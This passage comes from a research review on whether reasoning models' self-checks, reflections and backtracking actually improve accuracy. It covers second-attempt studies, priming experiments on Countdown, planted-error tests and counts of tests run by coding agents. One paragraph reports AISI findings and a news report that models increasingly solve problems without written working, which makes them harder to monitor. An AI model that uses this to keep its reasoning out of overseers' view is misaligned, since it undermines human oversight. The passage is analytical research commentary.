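| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

A net gain in accuracy on a second attempt doesn't by itself show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The smallest model was as likely to spoil a right answer as to correct a wrong one, and it gained because it started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. If 70% of its first answers had been right and the two rates had stayed the same, its accuracy would have fallen by about 9 points. Qwen2.5-7B was twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

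The researchers also report that second attempts help most when the model is uncertain. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. In a larger set of maths responses, the gain was 15.4 points for the most uncertain fifth and 5.8 points for the rest. But the uncertain responses were also wrong more often at first, which left more to correct. In a regression that controlled for the problem and for whether the first answer was right, uncertainty hardly predicted success on the second attempt. A smaller test with three other wordings found a strong relationship, so the evidence conflicts.

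Some experiments give a second attempt only to failures, so accuracy can't fall. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to invent trick questions that have a tempting wrong answer, such as the puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball. For each question that broke the rules, the model had to explain the failure, write itself advice and try again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but 85% of the new questions that failed did so for the same reason as before, most obviously by copying an existing puzzle. Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that most of the gain came from chance success on another try. Models marketed for their reasoning did no better than the others.

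### Following the answer through one response

A model often reaches an answer partway through a response and then keeps going. Comparing that first answer with the final one shows whether the later text improved accuracy. Both answers come from the same response, so differences in problem difficulty or in how well responses begin cannot distort the result.

Liu and colleagues began to address this question informally in their pilot study. They distinguished four patterns of reflection in the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, including confirming a right answer and correcting a wrong one. They called reflection superficial when it didn't lead to a better solution.

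*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five maths benchmarks. Some of the models were trained with reinforcement learning and others by imitating a stronger model. A language model found every line that gave a candidate answer, and a program checked whether each answer was right. The study defines a reflection as the text between one candidate answer and the next. A reflection is confirmatory if both answers are right or both are the same wrong answer, and corrective if a wrong answer is followed by a right one. The remaining reflections go from one wrong answer to a different one, or from right to wrong.

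Over 90% of reflections confirmed the earlier answer, and in most models fewer than 2% corrected it. The text after the first answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The labels seem fairly sound, since human readers accepted 94% of the candidate answers in a sample of 100 responses, but that check doesn't measure how many candidates the language model missed.

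The 2% figure understates how useful correction is, because most first answers are already right and a response can contain several reflections. Suppose 80 of 100 first answers are right and each response contains three reflections. If the model corrects four of the 20 wrong answers, it has corrected a fifth of its errors, but only 1.3% of its 300 reflections are corrective.

Results for one of the models, Qwen3-8B, are close to this example. Kang and colleagues trained a small detector to stop the model as soon as it had given a candidate answer. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and the number of tokens fell by 30%. If the detector stopped the model in the right places, the later text had, on balance, corrected about a fifth of the answers that were wrong at first. On AIME 2025, stopping early lowered accuracy by 5.8 points. The later text improves accuracy only a little for its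 length, but someone who needs the right answer to a hard problem may still want it.

A good check should confirm the first answer when that answer is right, so a high rate of confirmation isn't a fault in itself. A check fails when it confirms a wrong answer. Studies should therefore report the share of wrong answers that models correct and the share of right answers that they change to wrong ones, as well as the share of all reflections that change nothing.

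Some confirmation does seem to be unnecessary. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that studied R1-Zero, found that models often give a low probability to the word that starts such a reflection. Blocking "wait" when its probability was low shortened five models' responses by 8% to 19%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

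### Checks that change nothing

Models may rarely correct themselves because their checks mostly repeat the earlier reasoning. Chen and colleagues sorted the steps of R1's responses into 17 types and found plenty of simple self-monitoring, but few steps in which R1 worked out why an attempt had failed or changed its strategy as a result. They also examined the checks that R1 and QwQ-32B made after giving an answer. R1 turned only five wrong answers into right ones, and all five changes fixed the format, not the mathematics. QwQ-32B corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

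R1 solved 1,773 of the 1,931 MATH and AIME problems in the main dataset, so it had few wrong answers to correct. The counts are small, but they support the finding that late checks rarely correct a wrong answer. This may be changing, since Chen and colleagues found self-monitoring more effective in MiniMax-M2, a newer model.

They also took 62 responses in which R1 or QwQ-32B had failed to correct a wrong answer, and cut each one off after the wrong answer. They then added instructions and examples that prompted the model to look for the cause of the failure, consider what it could have done differently and adjust its strategy. The model then reached the right answer in 43 cases (69%).

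This shows that the models could often solve the problem after a bad start, but not that they could have noticed the mistake themselves, because the prompt revealed it by asking them to explain a failure. The experiment also had no group that simply tried again, and it included no right answers, so it couldn't measure how many of those the same prompt would have made wrong. These controls matter because, in Llama-3.1-8B, reconsideration made right answers wrong more often than it corrected wrong ones.

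Useful-looking steps are also common in responses that end up wrong. In the picture-puzzle test by Guo and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 250 puzzles wrong from beginning to end, but in 171 of them its response included a step that improved the candidate answer, the use of evidence or the consistency of the reasoning. The same was true of 114 of the 221 puzzles that MiniMax M3 got wrong from beginning to end. Counting these steps as recoveries would therefore overestimate how often the models recover.

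The same study shows how comparing early and final answers can distort the sample. The method needs a clear early answer and a clear final one, and many responses lack one or the other. The model Doubao gave both on only 132 of 400 puzzles. Its final accuracy was 86.4% on those puzzles, compared with 41.2% on the full set, and only 19 of the 132 first answers were wrong. A model may make few corrections in such a sample because it has few errors to correct. Models also get different puzzles wrong at first, so Guo and colleagues compared two models on 68 puzzles that both had initially got wrong. One corrected four and the other ten.

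### Right answers changed to wrong ones

Qwen Pilot (2026), a research team at Alibaba, described the opposite of the "aha moment", which it called an "Oops Moment". The model reaches a correct answer or line of reasoning, then reflects unnecessarily and ends with a wrong answer. The team noticed this while training Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. This was zero-RL training, so the finding bears more directly on emergence than most of the results above. In one of the team's examples, the model has a valid solution, writes "Wait, let me double check", adds a mistaken condition about non-isomorphic cycle graphs and changes its answer to 15.

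*FIPO*, a slide presentation on the team's research, reports that successful "aha moments" made up about 1% of responses and "Oops Moments" nearly 3% (Yang, 2026; not the researcher who ran the pass@k tests above). A language model labelled the reasoning by majority vote, and a second model checked the results. If the labels are right, reflection that changed the outcome lowered accuracy by about two points overall.

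This conflicts with the small net gains that Kang and colleagues found, but they studied finished reasoning models, whereas Qwen Pilot examined responses that a model wrote during training. A response that reaches the right answer and then replaces it with a wrong one earns no reward, so further training should discourage this, though only weakly if it occurs in 3% of responses. The slides give only one overall rate for each type of moment. Separate rates for early and late checkpoints would show whether the balance improves during training.

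Starting accuracy also matters here. A model that is usually right has more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct, so it could have more "Oops Moments" than "aha moments" even if its reflections were fairly good. If 80% of its first answers are right, it has to correct wrong answers at four times the rate at which it spoils right ones for the two to be equally common.

A researcher who looks for examples of reflection only among correct responses will find some in which a late check fixed a mistake, but will miss every case in which a late check replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

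### Checks before the first answer

Kang and colleagues' method tracks a model's answer through a response, so it misses every check the model makes before it has an answer. Suppose a model drops a minus sign in the third line of a solution, notices and fixes the mistake in the fifth, and reaches the right answer in the twentieth. The method would record a correct first answer and no corrective reflection, even though the model would have got the answer wrong without the check.

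On some problems, nearly all useful backtracking happens before the model gives its first answer. The Countdown puzzle states the target, so the model can check each combination, such as 30 + 25 − 3 − 4, against it. The model may reject ten combinations before it offers one as its answer. If that answer is right, the method counts it as a first-try success and attributes none of it to backtracking.

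Leaving out reflection before the first candidate answer probably matters most on hard problems. Kang and colleagues found that this answer came later in responses to AIME problems than in responses to MATH problems, and that models made fewer reflections after it. They interpret this to mean that models reflect more on easy problems than on hard ones. But the longer stretch before the answer, which their definition doesn't count, may contain a lot of checking and backtracking.

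The same limitation affects their comparison of models before and after reinforcement learning. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of first answers rose by 7.7 points, while the contribution of later reflections rose by only 0.1. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points. Both models had learned from long worked solutions beforehand, so they probably already had the habit of checking. The results are good evidence that reinforcement learning did little to improve what these models do after they have an answer. But counting right and wrong answers can't show whether the better first answers came from more accurate calculation, a better choice of method or more effective checks along the way.

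## Experiments that add or remove the behaviour

Comparing a model's own responses can't show whether a behaviour helps, because whatever led the model to use the behaviour may also have affected the answer. In an earlier example, 50 of 100 attempts at a problem contained an early mistake, and the model changed its plan in only 30 of those 50. An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher decides which attempts include the behaviour. If a researcher made the model change its plan in a random half of the 50 flawed attempts, about 40% of that half would succeed, compared with about 10% of the other half. This assumes that a forced change of plan works as well as a spontaneous one.

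The prompted second attempts in the previous section were an experiment of this kind, but the prompt changed several things at once. Most experiments on reasoning behaviours have the same weakness, so their control conditions are very important. Some researchers add or remove a behaviour before reinforcement learning and measure how much the model then improves, to test whether the behaviour helps it learn. Others edit a single response and check whether the answer changes.

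### Two models and one puzzle

The best-known experiment began with an unexplained difference between two base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. In March 2025, Gandhi and colleagues trained both on the Countdown number puzzle for 250 steps of PPO, with four responses per puzzle and a length cap of 1,024 tokens. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and the right format earned a bonus of 0.1.

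The two models started with similarly low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

Qwen's improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking, while Llama showed little of either throughout training. Even before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed substantially more of all four behaviours than Llama-3.2-3B, and more than Llama-3.1-70B, a model over 20 times its size. Gandhi and colleagues suspected that these starting habits explained why Qwen improved so much more. But the two families also differ in pretraining data and in many other ways, so to test this they needed to change the habits of one model and keep everything else the same.

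### Adding the behaviours before training

They did this by fine-tuning the models on small sets of worked examples before reinforcement learning, a step they call priming. For each set, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote solutions to 1,200 Countdown puzzles, 1,000 for training and 200 for evaluation. The models trained on each set for five passes.

Five of the seven priming datasets contained reasoning behaviours. One had all four, one had only backtracking, and three combined backtracking with verification, subgoal setting or backward chaining. The instructions to Claude were strict, and for the backtracking-only set they forbade it to verify answers, set subgoals or work backwards from the target.

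The remaining two datasets were controls. One had an empty reasoning section, and the other had placeholder tokens in that section, matched in length to the examples with all four behaviours. Gandhi and colleagues also made a version of the all-behaviours set with only wrong solutions.

| Priming examples | Llama-3.2-3B after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| All four behaviours | Comparable to Qwen's 60% or better |
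| Backtracking, alone or with one other behaviour | Large improvement |
| Empty reasoning section | About 30–35% |
| Placeholder tokens of matching length | About 30–35% |
| All four behaviours, wrong solutions only | Same as with correct solutions |

The placeholder control rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that priming helped only because it made Llama write more tokens. A model can in principle use extra tokens for extra computation regardless of their content, but here the extra tokens brought almost no benefit.

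Priming with wrong solutions can work because the later reinforcement learning checks every answer, so priming doesn't have to teach correct ones. A failed Countdown solution still shows how to try a combination, compare the result with the target and try another. That procedure helps a lot in this puzzle. If each combination has a 5% chance of being right, a model that tries 20 and recognises the right one succeeds 64% of the time, compared with 5% for a model that tries only one.

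After priming with all four behaviours, Llama did more backtracking and verification as reinforcement learning went on, but less backward chaining and subgoal setting. Yet backward chaining and subgoal setting each persisted when priming had paired them with backtracking alone. A decline during training therefore doesn't show that a behaviour is useless for the task, since the model may have had another behaviour that worked better.

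Priming could also remove the behaviours. After training on examples with an empty reasoning section, Qwen stopped using the behaviours it had started with and performed worse, which supports the claim that they had helped it. However, the empty examples discouraged all written reasoning, so the experiment can't separate the effect of losing checks from that of losing written arithmetic.

### What else priming may have changed

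Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the behaviours are a causal factor in how much a model improves under reinforcement learning. Their evidence is good for these two models and this puzzle, but it is weaker on which behaviour matters. All five behaviour datasets included backtracking, so the experiments don't establish whether verification or subgoal setting would have been enough without it.

The experiment also lacks a useful control, in which Claude would solve the same puzzles directly, with ordinary arithmetic and no search. Llama's behaviour-rich examples gave it practice at both backtracking and adding and multiplying in Countdown's format, and either could have helped. The other examples don't separate the two, because the empty and placeholder ones contain no worked arithmetic and the wrong solutions contain plenty of it alongside the backtracking.

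Countdown is an unusually favourable test for backtracking, because the model can compare every attempt with the stated target. In most maths problems, a wrong result may look like a right one. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that the useful behaviours probably depend on the task. Both models they trained were also small, with about three billion parameters each.

The main result is about accuracy after a whole training run. It doesn't directly show that backtracking made a particular response correct, although that is the most likely reason reinforcement learning amplified backtracking.

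This result is weak evidence against the claim that training creates new behaviours. Llama hardly backtracked or verified after 250 steps of reinforcement learning alone, and it started to do so only when it was first primed with examples of these behaviours. But the result comes from one model on one task. Zeng and colleagues saw verification rise three- to fourfold in the larger Llama-3.1-8B without any priming, though from a low but nonzero level.

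### Changing the pretraining text

Priming on Countdown puzzles might have taught Llama something specific to Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues tried to add the behaviours through general mathematical text. They first used Qwen-2.5-32B to search 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web pages, for the four behaviours. Backtracking and verification were infrequent even there.

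They then assembled two sets of OpenWebMath documents, one in which the classifier had found the behaviours and one with little sign of them. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote every document as a question, a line of thought and an answer, after which each set had 8.3 million tokens. They continued pretraining Llama-3.2-3B on each set separately, then applied reinforcement learning on Countdown. The model trained on the behaviour-rich set improved about as much as Qwen-2.5-3B and kept using the behaviours throughout. The model trained on the other set improved little and behaved much like the original Llama.

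This comparison partly fills the gap left by the priming controls, because both versions of Llama were trained on worked mathematics in the same format. A Qwen model had rewritten both training sets, so Llama is unlikely to have caught up merely by learning that model's style.

The two sets differed by more than the choice of documents, though. The paper's main text describes the rewriting as preserving each document's existing behaviours, but according to its appendix, the instructions for the behaviour-rich set explicitly called for thoughts that contained the behaviours, while those for the control set did not. This doesn't weaken the case that the behaviours helped, since a stronger contrast makes the test clearer. But Llama learned from text with added behaviours, so filtering ordinary web pages might have a smaller effect. Pages on which people check and correct themselves may also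 cover different material from pages on which they don't.

### Examples without dead ends

Fine-tuning can also make the behaviours rarer. Mistral-Small-24B verified less during reinforcement learning when Zeng and colleagues had first fine-tuned it on short maths solutions. The fine-tuned versions began reinforcement learning with much higher accuracy than the base model, but their maximum accuracy and response length were lower. This disadvantage grew with the amount of fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they fine-tuned on a general dataset instead.

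Together with the priming experiments, this suggests that fine-tuning before reinforcement learning helps or hurts depending on what the examples show. It is weaker evidence that verification itself raised Mistral's accuracy, because hundreds of steps of imitating short solutions probably also made the model's responses less varied, and that alone could limit what reinforcement learning can reward.

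A theoretical result suggests why models learn backtracking poorly from short correct solutions. Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, treat reasoning as finding a path through a map. The path starts at a fork with W branches, and only one branch ends at the target. Each branch has K pairs of junctions. L parallel roads join the two junctions in a pair, and a single road leads from each pair to the next. The simplified model chooses each move based only on the road it has just taken. It has no information about which branch ends at the target, so it will often enter a wrong one and have to come back.

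Wei and Kim first train this model to imitate shortest paths to the target. These paths never enter a wrong branch, so the model learns how to keep going forward but not how to retreat. Suppose it reaches a dead end and turns round. At the far side of each pair, one road continues the retreat and L roads lead back towards the dead end, so an untrained choice is right with probability 1/(L + 1). After a wrong choice, the model goes forward, as trained, all the way to the dead end again. To escape, it has to choose correctly at K pairs in a row.

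Wei and Kim prove that the expected time to reach the target is therefore on the order of

W × Lᴷ after imitation, and W × K after reinforcement learning

With three branches, five parallel roads and three pairs, these expressions equal 375 and 9. With ten pairs, the first rises to about 29 million and the second to 30. Reinforcement learning does better because the model trains on its own attempts, including those that enter a wrong branch. The reward includes a penalty for length, so the model gets a higher reward for leaving a wrong branch quickly.

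They also prove that a fresh model can learn efficient backtracking by imitating the paths that the reinforcement-trained model produces. Imitation therefore works when the examples contain dead ends and recoveries, as Claude's Countdown solutions did, but fails with shortest paths, which omit them.

Before any further training, the model already chooses the retreating road with probability 1/(L + 1), or one time in six with five parallel roads. The theorem therefore shows that reinforcement learning can make backtracking reliable, but not that it can create backtracking from nothing. The setting is also far simpler than a language model, which can look back over everything it has written. The proof depends on the length penalty, which the runs by Zeng and colleagues didn't have, although Wei and Kim expect a fixed limit on length to have much the same effect.

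### Altering a written step

Researchers have to interfere with a response to test whether a behaviour matters within it. The previous section described two such tests. Accuracy fell by 3.8 points when Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, but hardly changed when another group blocked hesitant uses of "wait".

A more basic test is whether the model's written reasoning affects its answer at all, since a written check can't help otherwise. Jia and Mu tested this in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (September 2026) by planting errors. They mostly used Gemma-2-9B-IT, an instruction-tuned Google model, and started from 7,691 questions that it had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the solution, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there.

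On GSM8K's word problems, the researchers changed a number or an arithmetic operation. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, they changed the argument, for example by adding a confident statement of a wrong answer or reversing a conclusion. The model could then carry the error through to a wrong answer, ignore it and answer correctly, or point it out and correct it.

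| Test | Accuracy without alterations | Error carried through | Error ignored | Error openly corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% | 94.5% | 1.6% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% | 41.5% | 36.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% |

Jia and Mu conclude that the written steps have more influence on tasks the model finds harder. The pattern also appears within MMLU, where the questions all have the same format. The model carried the error through in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7% in the global facts category.

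Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty, and only 0.8% to the kind of alteration. This is hard to accept as a general rule, because the kind of alteration clearly mattered in multistep arithmetic, one of the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. In their own results for that task, changed numbers carried through in 64.5% of cases, while changes to the argument carried through in at most about 24%.

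If a model ignores a planted error, the original step may still have been useful. The question is still in the model's context, and a short word problem is easy to work out again. The model might normally rely on its third line and go back to the question only when that line looks wrong. So the 94.5% for GSM8K shows that the model could manage without the step, but not that it normally does.

The open corrections are more relevant to verification. In those cases, the response contained a known error, the model wrote that something was wrong, and it then reached the right answer. Planting the same errors in the responses of a base model and its reinforcement-trained version would be a good way to test whether training makes checks more effective, not just more common.

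Such a study would need better labels than these. Jia and Mu used a judge model to separate silent recoveries from open corrections, and tried four versions of its prompt. Among continuations that reached the right answer, the share labelled as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across the four versions. Two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed on 97.4% of them, so the distinction is clear enough to human readers. They found fewer open corrections than the judge had, which means the table overstates how often Gemma corrected itself. The figures for errors carried through are much more reliable, because they depend mainly on whether the final answer was wrong.

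Jia and Mu repeated the test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. It carried fewer errors through, and the judge, using its main prompt, found that it corrected more of them. They attribute this to reinforcement learning, but the model learned by imitating R1's solutions and had no reinforcement learning of its own. The result suggests that a model can learn effective self-correction from examples, which fits the priming experiments, but it doesn't show what reinforcement learning adds.

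A model's inherited reliance on its written steps may also depend little on post-training. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more, independent of post-training.

The ideal removal experiment would switch off verification inside the network without affecting anything else. Jia and Mu tried something close to this. They could predict fairly well from Gemma's internal activations whether it would ignore, correct or carry through an error. They then tried to change the outcome by adding a fixed pattern to those activations while the model wrote. In 11,556 responses, adding a single pattern did not change the outcome at any strength they tried. Combining eight patterns changed about a quarter of the cases in which the model would have carried the error through, and only at the strongest setting. For now, researchers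 who want to remove a behaviour mostly have to change the text instead of the activations.

### Skipping the reasoning

A blunter test is to make the model answer without written reasoning. The blog post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* reports such a test on a model trained with reinforcement learning to approve or reject loan applications. The reward depended on a hidden rule, such as approving Canadian applicants. When the trained model wrote its reasoning before deciding, its decisions followed the rule 99.5% of the time.

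Andy Arditi, who ran the test, then forced each response to begin with the decision. 73.6% of decisions followed the rule with the original prompt, which still asked for an analysis, and 81.3% did with a prompt that asked only for a decision. The post argues that the reasoning was mostly vestigial, meaning that it was left over from training but no longer did much, and attributes the lost accuracy to the unfamiliar format.

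Format clearly matters, since changing the prompt alone made a difference of nearly eight points. But "vestigial" seems too strong, because even with the better prompt, mistakes rose from 0.5% of decisions to 18.7%. If guessing would be right half the time, the model kept only about 63% of its advantage over guessing. Some of the missing 37% may be due to the unfamiliar format and some to the loss of reasoning that helped, but the test can't separate them. Briefly training the model further on immediate decisions would remove the unfamiliarity and show how much of the gap remained.

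The task also depends on a single fact in the application, which a model can easily use without writing anything down. Competition maths needs many steps that depend on earlier ones, so the result is weak evidence about checks in a long solution.

The post's explanation of how useless text survives is more widely relevant, because reinforcement learning makes everything in a successful response more likely, including parts that contributed nothing. In earlier experiments that support this, Arditi and colleagues varied the hidden rule and recorded how often the model mentioned the fact that the rule depended on. The model tended to mention that fact more after training if using it had correlated with correct decisions beforehand, and less if using it had correlated with wrong ones.

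One rule was to approve applicants whose net income was negative. An untrained model that discusses income will usually favour applicants with a high income, which is wrong under this rule, so training discouraged talk of income. How much the model discussed income depended on whether doing so was associated with reward early in training. The same could happen with "let me double-check". If the phrase went with correct answers early in training, it could spread and then persist after the model no longer needed it. A penalty on length would probably remove much of this text, as a commenter suggested and the post's author accepted.

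### Checks that leave no words

Removing the words of a check doesn't necessarily remove the check. Late in Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown run, Qwen no longer commented on its failed attempts but still compared each result with the target. Deleting every comment from these responses would remove almost nothing and leave accuracy unchanged, but that wouldn't show that verification had stopped mattering.

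Stronger models can leave out much more than a comment. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, including the need to write reasoning down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

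Base models of different generations may also differ in this ability, so two of them could show the same rate of written verification but differ greatly in how much reasoning they do without writing it out.

When a model can solve a problem without visible working, both kinds of evidence in this section's later experiments are weaker. If the number of written checks falls during training, the model may be checking less or may have stopped writing its checks down. If an edit to the text leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have done the important work elsewhere. Solving a problem without visible working doesn't prove that the model checked itself, however, because it may have calculated correctly without checking.

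### Counting what agents do

Some checks are actions, which software can record whether or not the model mentions them. One example is a test run by a coding agent, a language model that reads and edits files and runs programs to complete a task. Each test leaves a log entry, so researchers can count tests without a word list and usually without a judge model.

*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, October 2026) reports such a count for Qwen3.5-9B, which was trained with GRPO to repair faulty software. The model went through a pool of 1,058 tasks twice. It ran an average of 2.87 tests per attempt in the first ten updates of the first pass and 1.58 in the first ten updates of the second, a fall of 45%. Two other versions of the training produced falls of 44% and 57%. The version with the 57% fall had a dedicated tool for running tests, and the software around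 the model reminded it to check its work.

The GRPO run raised the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repairs, from 42.2% to 47.8%. Accuracy therefore rose as verification fell, at least over the run as a whole.

The fall has several possible explanations. The model may have learned to write correct repairs with less trial and error, or it may have skipped useful tests because its repairs often passed without them. It had also already trained on the same pool of tasks before the second pass. Tang and colleagues trained each version only once and don't claim to know the cause.

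They did, however, try to restore some of the testing. They changed the tool that prepares a finished repair so that it automatically ran related tests, and had the software report any failures to the model. They then compared the old and new set-ups using the same model and 46 tasks, with four attempts per task. The success rate rose by 6.3% with the new set-up.

That is a proper but small experiment on verification. The 6.3% gain is relative to the earlier success rate, and each set-up had only 184 attempts. If half of the attempts had succeeded before the change, the gain would be about six more successes, which could easily be luck. The change also introduced summaries of what the model had and hadn't checked.

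Tang and colleagues found similar evidence in a larger comparison. They took one model at the end of the first pass and continued its training twice, once with the old tools and once with tools that they kept improving. The improvements included the automatic tests, better reminders about testing and a way to undo bad edits. On 1,442 new tasks, the version with improved tools solved 2.6 percentage points more, with an uncertainty range of 0.9 to 4.3. It is fairly likely that the improvements together helped on these tasks, but the range doesn't account for chance variation between training runs, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the tests from the effects of the other improvements.

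In a later round, Tang and colleagues asked the model to run an additional test itself whenever the automatic tests had produced no evidence about the repair. The success rate fell by 2.3%, and they dropped the idea. With 184 attempts in each condition, this drop could also be due to chance.
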